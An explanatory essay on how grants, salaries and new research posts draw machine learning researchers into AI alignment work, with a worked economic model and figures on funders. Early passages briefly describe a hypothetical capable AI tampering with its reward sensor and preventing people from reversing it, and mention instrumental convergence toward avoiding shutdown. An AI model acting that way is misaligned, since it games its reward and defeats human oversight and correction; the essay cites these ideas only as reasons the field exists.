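# How grants, salaries and new jobs draw machine learning researchers into alignment research

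## What a paid opening changes in the decision to switch

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, a grant announcement from the British government's AI Security Institute, also includes avoiding harmful side effects and keeping the systems under human oversight. Alignment is difficult because engineers train a system to score well on something they can measure, and the measure only approximates what they want. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 essay for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky described a program that learns to play Atari games by maximising the score. A more capable program working outside a game could collect the maximum reward by tampering with the sensor that reports it and stopping anyone from changing it back.

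Technical AI safety includes alignment research as well as robustness (whether a system behaves reliably in conditions that were absent from its training), interpretability (working out how a model reaches its outputs), evaluation and monitoring. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the technical agenda to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that named five problems, including reward hacking, of which the tampered sensor is an example. By the count in *Whose Safety?* (2026), the field's share of accepted papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

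Most of the skills that alignment research needs already exist in ordinary machine learning. Dewey (2017), then Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, made this point when he explained that money could help directly because people with those skills were working on other things. Switching means that a machine learning researcher moves most of their working time from other research into alignment or technical AI safety. A professor who lets one student try an alignment project has not switched, and neither has someone who leaves one safety organisation for another. Moves between safety organisations happen often enough to matter. For example, when Resolution, a large new nonprofit institute, announced who would work there, its list included researchers from the UK institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, an interpretability group. Such moves add nothing to headcounts of the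 field, which usually use full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one).

### The researchers and the openings

A doctoral student loses least by switching, because she has few publications and little reputation to protect. But she needs a supervisor who accepts the topic and an income until she graduates, and the income tends to come through the supervisor. Dewey explained that a typical academic grant pays for part of a professor's time and much of the time of several students, so one professor's decision can determine whether those students switch too.

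A tenured professor already has a secure job, but she is short of money for students and computing, and by switching she risks her standing among the specialists who review her papers. Karnofsky judged in 2016 that the culture and institutions of AI research gave people little incentive to engage with risks from advanced systems. A company scientist typically earns far more than an academic and has better equipment, so universities and nonprofits are at a disadvantage in recruiting her. But she may be able to switch by transferring to her employer's safety team.

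Recruiters also approach people outside machine learning. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) tries to make the move easier for established mathematicians by sorting questions by branch of mathematics and including open problems that people with no background in AI safety can attempt. The openings below work mainly through pull factors, which are things a new field offers (money, a job, computing power) that attract people whether or not their beliefs have changed.

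A research grant pays for a project while the researcher stays in their present job. Funders often award grants through a request for proposals, a public call for projects on topics the funder has chosen. In *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences offered grants in two sizes, up to $1 million and from $1 million to $5 million or more, for one to three years. Grants can also include resources other than money. *The Alignment Project*, the British government's listing for its own programme, offers dedicated computing "beyond typical academic reach".

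A fellowship gives a newcomer time to do research, often under a mentor. Current examples include MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, and Garg compares the projects they list in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*. Fellowships differ a good deal in what they provide. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* offers doctoral students $7,000 a year for conferences and computing but no tuition or living stipend, so it mainly helps students who already have an income.

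The remaining two openings, salaries and permanent posts, are easy to confuse because they come in the same contract. Raising a salary makes each job more attractive, while creating a permanent post, meaning a job with no end date, adds a job. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes an employer doing both. Resolution is hiring rapidly and sets pay well above nonprofit and academic norms, but it declines to match the equity (company shares) offered by frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models.

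Coefficient Giving, the foundation called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Governments and companies also fund it, often jointly. The Alignment Project has £27 million from a coalition that, according to UK AISI, includes Canadian and Australian government institutes, Anthropic and Microsoft. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces a $7.5 million contribution to the same fund. The frontier companies also create jobs of their own.

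### When a researcher is willing to move

Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, estimated how much pay scientists give up for the freedom to publish. He surveyed biologists who were finishing postdoctoral positions and had just looked for jobs, and compared the offers of those who held several at once. Able scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom, so a comparison across different people would hide what anyone gives up. Within one person's offers, firms that let their scientists publish paid about 25% less. The sample was small, and biologists choosing whether to publish face a different decision from computer scientists choosing what to work on.

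The pay cut scientists accept to do science probably understates how much they value it. Myers (2024) presents Stern's model in a set of lecture slides, *The Economics of Science*. In the model, a scientist's satisfaction with a job equals the wage plus, if the job allows science, a taste for science scaled by ability. Firms also gain from letting staff publish, because they hear of discoveries earlier, and they share part of that gain with the scientist as pay. The observed pay cut is therefore the scientist's taste for science minus their share of the firm's gain, so someone who accepts a 25% cut may have been willing to accept 30%.

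The same reasoning carries over to alignment research, with the worth a researcher puts on the work in place of the freedom to publish. A researcher is willing to move when

*safety pay + money value placed on the work − switching cost > present pay.*

The money value of alignment research is the pay cut a person would accept to do it instead of their present work. It rises with belief in the risk, but it also depends on interest in the problems and respect for the people working on them, so it is rarely zero. Switching cost is the expertise, reputation, publications, seniority and time a researcher loses by changing subject. "Present pay" should mean the pay from the person's best alternative. For a doctoral student, that is the company salary she could earn after graduation, not her low stipend.

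Because all the terms are yearly, the cost of switching has to be spread over the years a researcher spends in the new field. Suppose switching costs a researcher $250,000 in total. That is $50,000 a year over five years, but $125,000 a year over a two-year grant, before counting the cost of going back. A permanent post can therefore attract someone whom a short grant with the same yearly pay would not.

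A researcher who is willing to switch to alignment also needs a post to move into. The number who switch is therefore the smaller of the posts available and the qualified people willing to take them.

### A worked example

In an invented example, 1,000 qualified machine learning researchers each earn $300,000 a year. Safety posts pay $200,000, and switching costs each researcher $50,000 a year. One hundred of them believe the risk is serious and value safety work at $200,000 a year. The other 900 value it at $20,000.

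For a persuaded researcher, the left-hand side is $200,000 + $200,000 − $50,000 = $350,000. This is more than $300,000, so she is willing to switch. For an unpersuaded researcher, it is $200,000 + $20,000 − $50,000 = $170,000, so he stays where he is. The number of people willing to switch is 100, however many posts there are.

If 100 researchers are willing to switch and there are 40 posts, 40 people move and 60 stay behind. If funders then pay for another 40 posts, 80 people move, though nobody has changed their mind. With 200 posts, only 100 people move and the other 100 posts stay empty. Funding still more posts would then have no effect, and getting more people to move would take persuasion or better pay.

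Raising pay from $200,000 to $300,000 costs employers an extra $100,000 per hire and attracts no one new, because an unpersuaded researcher needs more than $330,000 to switch. At $335,000, the sum for the unpersuaded reaches $305,000 and all 1,000 researchers become willing to switch. If employers then fill the 200 posts at random, about 20 go to persuaded researchers and about 180 to unpersuaded ones.

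| Posts | Safety pay | Willing | Move | Applicants per place | Unfilled posts | Unpersuaded among those who move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $200,000 | 100 | 40 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | $200,000 | 100 | 80 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | $200,000 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 100 | 0 |
| 200 | $335,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 5 | 0 | about 180 |

The elasticity of switching is the percentage change in the number of people who move when pay or funding changes by one per cent. In the example, the elasticity of willingness with respect to pay is zero from just above $150,000, the least a persuaded researcher would accept, to $330,000, where 900 more people become willing to move at once. An economist who watched pay rise from $200,000 to $300,000 would wrongly conclude that pay has no effect, when a further rise of $35,000 would make those 900 people willing. Real researchers differ by degrees, so the real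 response must be smoother, but evidence from a limited range of pay can still mislead in the same way.

Belief in the work also has to pass a threshold before a researcher will move. At a salary of $200,000, she switches only if she values the work itself at more than $150,000. If news raised that value from $20,000 to $100,000 for all 900 unpersuaded researchers, any survey would show a large change of opinion, yet none of them would apply. But the pay they require would fall from $330,000 to $250,000, which would make later pay rises more effective.

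The expensive route also changes who does the work. Going from 100 filled posts at $200,000 to 200 at $335,000 raises the wage bill from $20 million to $67 million a year, so each extra person costs $470,000. If employers hire at random, the number of persuaded researchers in safety posts falls from 100 to about 20. If employers could recognise the persuaded researchers and hire them first, they would have 100 persuaded and 100 unpersuaded. Whether a change in the kind of people who come (a selection effect) does harm depends on how much conviction matters to the quality of alignment research, which these figures don't measure. An unpersuaded researcher may do excellent work on a problem somebody else has specified, but she may also drift back towards her old subject wherever the funder cannot check.

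### Telling the limits apart

So there are three limits on the flow: posts, pay and belief. Each leaves traces that an outsider can look for.

If the limit is the number of posts or grants, more qualified people want them than can have them, which economists call rationing. Every new place fills quickly, with people who resemble those already in the field. If the limit is pay or belief, places stay open and employers complain of a shortage of candidates. Finding out which of the two it is then requires either raising pay enough to change somebody's decision or asking the people who turned the offer down why they did.

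Economists have long used the number of applicants per place to judge how attractive a job is. Holzer, Katz and Krueger (1991) recall in *Job Queues and Wages* that in 1945 Friedman and Kuznets judged medicine more attractive than dentistry, given earnings at the time, because more than four times as many people applied each year to American medical schools as to dental schools. In Holzer and colleagues' own simple model, workers can apply for only one job at a time and employers choose among applicants at random. An applicant's chance of success is then one divided by the number of applicants, and queues lengthen at the better jobs until all openings are equally worthwhile to apply for.

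Researchers consider the competition before they apply. If 100 are willing to take 40 posts, some will decide that an application isn't worth two weeks' work, so the number of applicants will understate the shortage of posts. Myers accounts for this in an analysis of targeted calls for biomedical research. He first estimates how many rivals each scientist expects, then estimates the scientist's own decision given that expectation. Leaving out the rivals made scientists look much less responsive to money than they were, because bigger prizes also bring more competition.

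Other errors push the count up. Holzer and colleagues warn that unqualified people apply for good jobs, and one candidate may apply to four fellowships and be counted in all four queues. A short queue also doesn't prove that a job is unattractive. Faberman and Menzio (2016), in *Evidence on the Relationship between Recruiting and Starting Wage*, drew on the same employer survey project as Holzer and colleagues and found that vacancies with higher starting wages received fewer applications per week and took longer to fill. One likely reason is that better-paid jobs require skills that fewer people have, which would apply fairly strongly to senior alignment posts.

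In the first round of the Alignment Project, the level of competition depends on which applications are counted. UK AISI received more than 800 applications and awarded 60 grants, or over 13 applications per grant. Its reviewers shortlisted 101 after judging relevance, feasibility, team capability and other criteria, which leaves about 1.7 serious candidates per grant. The true level of competition probably lies somewhere between, because the size of the shortlist also reflects how many full proposals the reviewers could handle. Some applicants already worked in the field, so the 800 applications include people seeking funding to stay in it as well as people who want to enter. The winners include both LawZero, a nonprofit that already works on safe AI, and economists at Yale and MIT who brought tools from the study of incentives.

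There are also signs that a shortage of people to hire, rather than of money, can be the limit. According to Resolution, Coefficient Giving gave it $108 million outright and made a further $52 million depend on a combination of hiring success and computing needs. Funders attach such conditions when they are unsure that a grantee can use the money to hire staff. Both shortages can occur in the same year, with recent graduates queuing for fellowships while an institute searches for senior theorists, so any claim that the field as a whole is short of money, or short of talent, is suspect.

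Belief in the risk is the hardest factor to observe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)? (2025)* reports that only 21% of the AI experts it surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that systems with very different goals would seek similar means, such as resources and protection from being switched off. Respondents who knew more of the field's concepts also saw more risk. The paper suggests that scepticism comes largely from unfamiliarity. If so, many potential recruits may never have encountered the argument. But people who are already worried also read more about the risk, and a survey taken at one time can't show which came first. Even a researcher who accepts the argument may value the work at $100,000 rather than $150,000.

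### Why cause is hard to establish

The effect of a grant or job is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). Campos and Schiff illustrate this in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* with an imagined grantee, Alice. Her output alone doesn't measure the effect of her grant, because without it the money might have gone to Bob, or Alice might have followed another line of research, better or worse. Similarly, if Alice switched to alignment research after receiving a grant, she might have switched anyway, using her own savings or somebody else's grant, and no one observes whether she would have.

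Comparing years of high and low funding can't show how much paid openings influence researchers' decisions to switch, because worry about AI motivates both researchers and funders. Open Philanthropy made the field a priority in 2016 because Karnofsky thought there was at least a 10% chance of AI as consequential as the agricultural or industrial revolution within 20 years. Resolution likewise justifies its grant by the prospect that superintelligence could arrive within a few years. A researcher who has followed the same developments may reach the same conclusion in the same month. If she then takes a funded post, those developments led to both the funding and her move.

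The clearest case is 2023. ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022; an open letter then called for a pause in AI development, Geoffrey Hinton left Google with a warning, and hundreds of professors and company heads signed a statement about the risk of extinction. Campos and Schiff describe an influx of interested talent after these events, a rapid expansion of Open Philanthropy's grants for AI policy, and a surge of commercial investment that let companies offer extremely high wages. Belief in the risk and philanthropic funding both rose, which brings people in, but pay elsewhere also rose, which keeps them out. Safety's share of accepted papers rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024, by the count in *Whose Safety?*, and either belief or money could explain that timing. Better models may also have contributed, by giving researchers systems on which they could at last test their ideas.

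The second difficulty is that funding can also persuade researchers that the problem matters. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* advises newcomers to read about the funder's motivations and the threats it has in mind before choosing a topic. In 2017, Dewey described a deliberately personal approach, in which planning grants gave his team time to talk to professors about where their interests met. After a workshop for grantees and possible grantees, he reported that the academics had quickly taken up the problems. Persuasion is still part of grantmaking, and MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* lists conversations that pitch potential grantees on neglected work among a trainee grantmaker's duties. Even without hearing an argument, a student may infer from the well-known names attached to a large programme, or from its budget alone, that serious people think the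 problem is important.

Suppose, in the invented example with 200 posts at $200,000, that the programme's publicity raises the value 50 unpersuaded researchers put on the work to $200,000, so that 150 people move. The extra 50 would have stayed put without the programme, so the money caused their moves. They would also have stayed put without the change of belief. Because each was necessary, it makes no sense to divide the credit between them. A funder deciding whether to spend again needs to compare what happens with and without the programme, and doesn't need to know why the researchers moved. Someone who wants to know whether salaries alone would have worked needs to compare what happens with and without the change of belief.

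Asking researchers why they moved has a related weakness. When posts double from 40 to 80 in the example, all 80 researchers can truthfully say they came because of the risk. An interviewer would conclude that belief drives the field, even though the new posts caused the whole increase. Researchers who were persuaded but found no post could correct that impression, but they are still in their old jobs, where interviewers seldom look. Working in the field can also change what people believe. A researcher who came for the salary may be worried herself after two years among worried colleagues, and remember having always been worried.

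Better evidence would require funding that reaches some people and not others for reasons unrelated to their beliefs. Myers describes an example in American medical research. Reviewers at the National Institutes of Health score each application, but the agency funds by rank, so whether a given score wins funding depends on the competition. Azoulay and colleagues used this variation to estimate how public funding affects patents. A similar study for alignment would follow the 101 shortlisted applicants to the Alignment Project and compare what the lowest-ranked winners and the highest-ranked of the 41 unsuccessful applicants were working on two years later. That would measure how the money affected people who had already applied. It would not measure whether the call for applications itself persuaded anyone, since both groups had read it.

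## Research grants for people new to alignment

A funder who wants to support newcomers first has to get them to apply. In a typical call, the funder publishes a list of topics and asks for a short expression of interest. It then invites promising applicants to write a full proposal, and the winners get money for students, their own time and computing. Newcomers can drop out at any of these steps, and funders differ a good deal in how hard they try to prevent it.

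### How a call brings newcomers in

Machine learning researchers who have never read about alignment can't easily tell which of their skills would be useful there, but a grant programme's list of topics can show them. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) covered 21 research areas in five groups, many of which extend subjects that machine learning researchers already study. "Robust unlearning" means removing knowledge of dangerous topics, such as virology, from a trained model. "Activation monitoring" means using a model's internal signals to catch harmful behaviour. A researcher with years of work on data privacy or classifiers could begin on one of these with methods she already knows.

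Open Philanthropy also marked the areas it most wanted to fund and three for which it would set a high bar. It advised applicants choosing between several areas to avoid those three, which included conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. Both differ greatly from ordinary machine learning, so the ranking steered newcomers towards experiments on existing models. Open Philanthropy admitted that the list favoured areas its own evaluators knew.

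UK AISI organised the Alignment Project's topics by academic discipline and chose areas that it thought AI safety researchers underrated. OpenAI, which pays for part of the project, mentions complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography. A cryptographer can go straight to the cryptography questions without taking sides in debates about AI risk. The 2026 research agenda from Schmidt Sciences also draws on neighbouring fields, comparing misalignment to the principal-agent problem in economics, in which one person acts for another but has interests of their own, and to legal contracts that can't cover every eventuality.

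Lists like these make it easier for researchers to move into alignment, because they can use more of their existing expertise. They take a lot of work to write. According to MATS, a trainee grantmaker who drafts one section of a call for proposals at Coefficient Giving can expect to do a long literature review and have many conversations with outside experts.

Open Philanthropy asked applicants for only 300 words at first and aimed to reply within two weeks, so a speculative application took little time. It encouraged people to apply even if they weren't sure they would accept a grant. A job candidate could ask for money to start a university lab, for instance, while still considering a career in industry. The foundation said it was running the program partly as an experiment to gauge demand for funding.

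Newcomers have a harder time in review because funders usually want evidence that applicants can do the work. Schmidt Sciences judges whether a team has relevant technical expertise, and warns that proposals often fail because their methods are vague or because they propose a benchmark without showing that it measures the right thing. Newcomers seem especially likely to make the second mistake, since they haven't yet learned which measurements the field distrusts.

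Shortlisted applicants to the Alignment Project each worked with a "research sponsor" for four weeks before submitting a full application, according to the timetable in *The Alignment Project*. UK AISI says its staff helped them improve their plans, budgets and explanations of how the research would reduce risk. But applicants had to be shortlisted to get this help, and team capability was also one of the criteria for shortlisting.

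Some funders don't accept open applications. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, distributes $12 million from Open Philanthropy to academics and independent researchers. According to its page *Grantmaking*, it considers only people nominated by experts with a strong track record, because it lacks the staff to evaluate more. A newcomer who doesn't know one of these experts can't get one of these grants, even with a good idea.

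### What the money pays for

| Call | Total | Size of each grant | Length | Applications | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Superalignment Fast Grants (December 2023) | $10M | $100,000 to $2M; $150,000 for students | one year for students | – | – |
| Schmidt Sciences, AI Safety Science (awards February 2025) | $10M | about $370,000 on average | – | – | 27 |
| Open Philanthropy, technical AI safety (2025) | about $40M | usually $50,000 to $5M | usually 6 months to 2 years for a project | – | – |
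| The Alignment Project (2025–26) | £27M | £50,000 to £1M | – | 800+ | 60 |
| Schmidt Sciences, Trustworthy AI (2026) | – | up to $1M, or $1M to $5M+ | 1 to 3 years | – | – |

A dash marks a figure that is missing from the funder's pages on the call.

OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* made the most direct appeal to newcomers. Applicants needed no experience of alignment, and OpenAI said it was actively looking for people who wanted to work on it for the first time. The grants supported research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI ran the programme with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. According to a comment on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, at least half the money came from Schmidt Futures, one of his philanthropic organisations.

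The student fellowship, the most unusual part, provided a $75,000 stipend and another $75,000 for computing and research costs. OpenAI hoped to pay the computing money directly to students rather than through their universities, so that they could decide how to use it. This would loosen supervisors' control over what students study, though students would still need a supervisor willing to accept their topic. In return, grant winners had to send a brief email every quarter and make their results public at the end. They could also join a Slack workspace with OpenAI's researchers and other people working on alignment, which would give newcomers some of the colleagues they lacked at their own institutions.

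Open Philanthropy's 2025 call covered a wider range of needs, from credits for running experiments on commercial models to enough money to found an organisation. The foundation expected to decide on small grants after reading a written plan and holding a short video call. New faculty members and people looking for faculty jobs could apply for funding to start a lab. This is a good time to influence what someone works on, because a new professor has not yet hired students or bought equipment for a particular subject.

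Open Philanthropy had earlier paid explicitly for two doctoral students to consider switching to alignment. It gave Princeton University $500,000 over four years for teaching and research by Jennifer Sun and Xinyi Chen, students of Elad Hazan who had been working on optimisation algorithms. That comes to $62,500 per student per year, less than half the yearly value of OpenAI's fellowship, but the funding lasts for most of a doctorate. The foundation's notice of the grant doesn't record whether either student made the move. Open Philanthropy also pointed applicants to a separate programme of career development and transition funding for individuals at any career stage.

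Schmidt Sciences began with a smaller programme, announced in *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025), which funded 27 projects on testing and evaluating language models. The winners also got computing power from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and access to OpenAI's models. Schmidt Sciences presented the programme partly as a way to use academic expertise that was going to waste for lack of resources.

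The 2026 call is more ambitious and probably less welcoming to someone who just wants to try the subject. Schmidt Sciences is most interested in its larger grants, for which it gives priority to projects that are clearly a primary focus for the lead researcher, and this comes close to requiring a switch to alignment. A professor who wanted to give one student an alignment project would do better to apply for a smaller grant, though the funder prefers collaborations between several labs for those too. Applicants for either size of grant can request computing time, credits for commercial models and help from software engineers.

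Schmidt Sciences also limits indirect costs, the charge that universities add for buildings and administration, to 10%, so at least $900,000 of a $1 million grant goes to the project. The university gets much less for overhead than it would from a typical American government grant of the same size, so administrators may be less enthusiastic about the grant than the researchers are.

The Alignment Project offered computing from Amazon Web Services and possible investment from private funders for commercial ideas. Grantees can also test their ideas on a researcher who already knows the field, according to *The Alignment Project*. This is the most substantial help for people without alignment colleagues among the calls described here.

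The same institute's Challenge Fund has less convenient payment terms. According to UK AISI's *Grants*, researchers could win between £50,000 and £200,000, but the institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after they report progress against milestones. A university can cover a student's salary while it waits for the money, but a small nonprofit may struggle to. The fund also looks for research that wouldn't happen without its money, and it's up to applicants to argue that theirs wouldn't, though they have an obvious interest in saying so.

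University rules can also slow newcomers down. A joint call on risks from large numbers of interacting AI agents offered awards of up to $300,000 or $1 million from a pool of about $10 million. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* reserves the smaller tier for exploratory work and pilot studies, which suits newcomers. But University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others* requires the university's academics to request an administrator first and to submit every document at least five working days before the deadline.

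### Who applied, and how many were new

The Alignment Project is the only one of the main programmes to have published a count of its applicants. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. That averages fewer than two per institution, so the call evidently reached well beyond the few places known for alignment research. The 60 winning projects were more concentrated, coming from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

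At most 7.5% of applications succeeded. By comparison, the AI Safety Fund, which leading AI companies and several philanthropists set up in 2023, chose 11 grantees from over 100 proposals, or around 10%, in the round described in Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly makes small grants to individuals and new projects, accepted 159 of 825 applications, or 19%, in the 11 months to March 2024, as Zhang, Parikh and colleagues report. Its grants averaged about $38,000, and some were for causes other than AI.

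These rates aren't a reliable guide to which funder had the highest standards, because a short first form attracts people who would never write a full proposal. Those applicants lower the success rate without making competition among serious candidates tougher. All three funders rejected far more applicants than they accepted, but some of those rejected were surely unqualified, so the figures are only weak evidence of rationing.

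None of the funders has published how many of its winners were newcomers. Open Philanthropy wrote in its 2025 call that it had seen many researchers switch into safety and produce influential work, but gave no figures. It also hasn't published how many applicants that call drew. With $40 million and grants between $50,000 and $5 million, it could have funded anything from eight projects to 800. OpenAI posted neither the number of applicants nor a list of winners on the pages that advertised the Fast Grants.

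Judging by the names they have published, funders appear to have supported both established alignment researchers and people known for other work. An earlier Open Philanthropy call for alignment projects that used deep learning awarded $15.7 million to 23 listed recipients, nearly all of them at universities. Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT and David Krueger at Cambridge had already worked on alignment for years, while David Blei at Columbia was known for statistical methods of finding topics in large collections of text. The grant could have paid for something new for Blei, but the list doesn't show whether it changed how he spent most of his time.

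Some well-known researchers appear repeatedly among grant winners and advisers. Yoshua Bengio won one of Schmidt Sciences' first 27 grants and sits on the advisory board of the Alignment Project, which also funded LawZero, which he founded. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon also won a Schmidt grant and sits on the same board. Funders turn to people whose judgement they trust, but a grant to someone who already works on safety supports another project without bringing anyone new into the field, unless it pays for a new student.

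Schmidt Sciences also funded Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, a book that criticises exaggerated claims about AI. Narayanan is a prominent sceptic of the more alarming predictions about AI, yet he found a programme on testing language models worth applying to. The grant worked as a pull factor should, because the funder got research on a safety problem from someone who hadn't adopted its view of the risk.

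The clearest signs of newcomers are among the Alignment Project's grantees, who include the Yale and MIT economists. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E Faculty Among AI Alignment Project Awardees* describes two more projects by researchers from outside the usual alignment community. Ben Van Roy will build a mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk. John Duchi, a statistician, leads a project with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari on what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences.

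A project by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, also at Stanford, shows why it is hard to say who has switched to alignment. Silverstein and a colleague had already developed a training method, based on ideas from physics, that follows a known probability distribution. UK AISI is paying to test the method at a larger scale and to see whether this predictability helps engineers steer a model towards safer behaviour. The safety question may be new to the researchers, but if the method only turns out to train models faster, they could return to ordinary machine learning and lose very little.

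Ganguli also appears on Open Philanthropy's earlier list, under interpretability. The first grant may have drawn him into alignment research, where he stayed, or he may equally be a successful academic with broad interests who applies wherever his work fits. To find out which, someone would have to compare the share of his research that concerned alignment before the first grant, between the two, and after the second.

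### Did cuts to public science push academics towards these calls?

Academics might also have applied because they had lost other funding. The US National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's academic computer science, began cancelling large numbers of grants in April 2025. The White House then proposed cutting the foundation's budget by more than half. A professor who has lost a grant has more reason to apply for alignment funding, even if her opinion of AI risk hasn't changed.

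The American research cuts came too late to explain interest in most of the early programmes. OpenAI stopped taking applications in February 2024, and Schmidt Sciences had chosen its 27 projects by February 2025. Open Philanthropy's main deadline was 15 April 2025, just as the cancellations were starting, though it accepted some late applications until July. The cuts could have affected Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call and the Alignment Project, which was open from 30 July to 10 September 2025. But the Alignment Project drew applicants from 42 countries, so American cuts can explain only part of the interest. The first cancellations also fell mainly on research about diversity, misinformation and education, and much less on core machine learning.

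No funder has published figures on whether its applicants had recently lost other grants. A researcher could compare the names on cancelled grants with the Alignment Project's list of winners, but that would miss unsuccessful applicants. An effect after mid-2025 is plausible, but there is no direct evidence of one yet.

### What a short grant cannot offer

Most of these grants last between six months and three years. A doctorate in the United States often takes five years or more, and an assistant professor usually has about six years before her university decides whether to give her tenure. A two-year grant runs out well before that decision, and the colleagues and outside experts who judge her may know little about alignment. Funders can't award tenure, and a start-up grant helps only researchers who already have a job offer from a university.

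The short length of a grant matters less when renewal is likely. If a funder renews a researcher's one-year grant each year with probability *p*, she can expect to spend 1/(1 − *p*) years in the field, which is two years if *p* is 50% and five years if it is 80%. Spread over that time, the $250,000 switching cost from the earlier example is $125,000 a year at 50% and $50,000 a year at 80%. For someone who cares only about averages, raising the chance of renewal from 50% to 80% is worth as much as a pay rise of $75,000 a year. Most people dislike uncertainty, so a dependable promise of renewal would probably be worth more.

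Funders have struggled to keep such promises. OpenAI offered its student fellowship for one year "in the first instance" and hoped to continue it, but dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, three months after applications closed. The Meridian Institute, which managed the AI Safety Fund, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took over the fund and restricted the remaining money to narrow projects on urgent problems.

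The British programme also changed its plans. When UK AISI announced the 60 winners in February 2026, it said that applications for the next round would open that summer, and the UK government repeated this in its press release. Applications are now closed, and the institute is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expects to run other academic grant programmes, according to a later statement on the project's website, *The Alignment Project*. Anyone preparing a proposal for the second round, including the 41 shortlisted teams that did not win grants in the first, had to apply elsewhere or wait.

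The institute hasn't given a reason. Some of its alignment staff left in the same year. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons and would start a nonprofit to do alignment research. That nonprofit became Resolution, and other researchers from the alignment team joined it. The team had offered to support grantees throughout their projects, so these departures may have made a second round harder to run. This is a guess based on the timing, and a change in budget or priorities would explain it equally well.

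Short grants suit tenured professors best, because their jobs are secure and the grants pay for the students and computing they lack. As one would expect, professors dominate the published lists of academic winners. Their students take more of the risk, because a professor can return to her old subject when the money runs out, while a student may finish a doctorate in alignment just as the grants for it end.

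### How much money there is

Total funding has grown quickly, although newcomers can apply for only a small part of it. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. The foundation expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

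The figures in the next table cover AI safety in a broad sense, which for several funders includes policy work. They are rounded, and many of those for 2026 are estimates.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M, or about $400M with policy | over $1B | the foundation's forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | over $60M | about $350M | growth in the first half of the year, doubled |
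| OpenAI Foundation | none | about $250M | rough estimate from grants announced so far |
| Macroscopic Ventures | about $30M | about $100M | the funder's plan |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $35M | $20M to $40M | the funder's plan |
| Schmidt Sciences | about $10M | about $20M | rough estimate |
| Manifund | about $6M | about $6M | giving in the first half of the year, doubled |

Longview mainly advises wealthy donors, and Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that also funds work on cooperation between AI systems. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Manifund is a website where donors fund projects in public. Adding up a column would overstate the total, because funders give to one another's programmes. For example, the $12 million that FAR.AI distributes came from Open Philanthropy.

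The totals also depend heavily on which projects are counted. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* found that Open Philanthropy had funded only about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The foundation reports $168 million for the same year, mostly because it includes other technical research, security and training programmes. By the narrower measure, the Alignment Project was a large addition even at its original £15 million, though ARIA, a British research agency, had put much more, £59 million, into a single programme called Safeguarded AI.

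Open calls account for a modest share of the spending. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS, while the planned budget for the 2025 open call was about $40 million. Much of the growth in 2026 has gone to organisations Coefficient Giving already knows or has helped to create. It says that most of the grants of over $20 million it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026, including the money for Resolution. Its grantmakers also recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety nonprofit.

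The foundation also approves grants faster now, at least for people it wants to back. It approved an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, 12 days after their first conversation. Tsimerman is setting up an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The grant should therefore bring in newcomers, but they will apply to the institute rather than to the foundation.

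More donors may be on the way. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, began giving to AI safety in 2026, alongside work on health and the economic effects of AI. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, the Associated Press reported that month in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Its seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to Fortune (October 2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*. The founders could give enormous sums, but they can choose any cause and may take years. Resolution thinks these two sources may soon bring an enormous amount of money into AI safety. Coefficient Giving also expects philanthropic funding to grow, but says it's unclear by how much or when.

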